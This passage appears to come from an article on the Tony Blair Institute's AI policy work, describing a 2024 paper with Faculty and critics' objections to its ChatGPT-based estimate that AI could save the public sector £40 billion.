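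*Governing in the age of AI*, an earlier paper in the programme, came out in 2024 jointly with the AI company Faculty. Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, signed the introduction. They described investment in AI as mostly "low-risk, high-reward" and said the benefits far exceeded the costs.

Critics have attacked the arithmetic behind such claims. Writing in the journal *Renewal*, Shearer and Davies recalled the ridicule that met the Institute's estimate that AI could save the public sector £40 billion. The Institute had used ChatGPT to categorise public-sector tasks and predict which ones AI could perform, and had then counted the savings "as like for like". The mockery was about the use of ChatGPT, which is the easier fault to correct because people who do the jobs could check a sample of its answers. The way the savings were counted is a more serious problem. If AI saves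 a nurse an hour a day, patients may well get better care, but the hospital's wage bill stays the same unless it employs fewer nurses. This is a criticism of the Institute's work, and nothing connects Sleat with the estimate.
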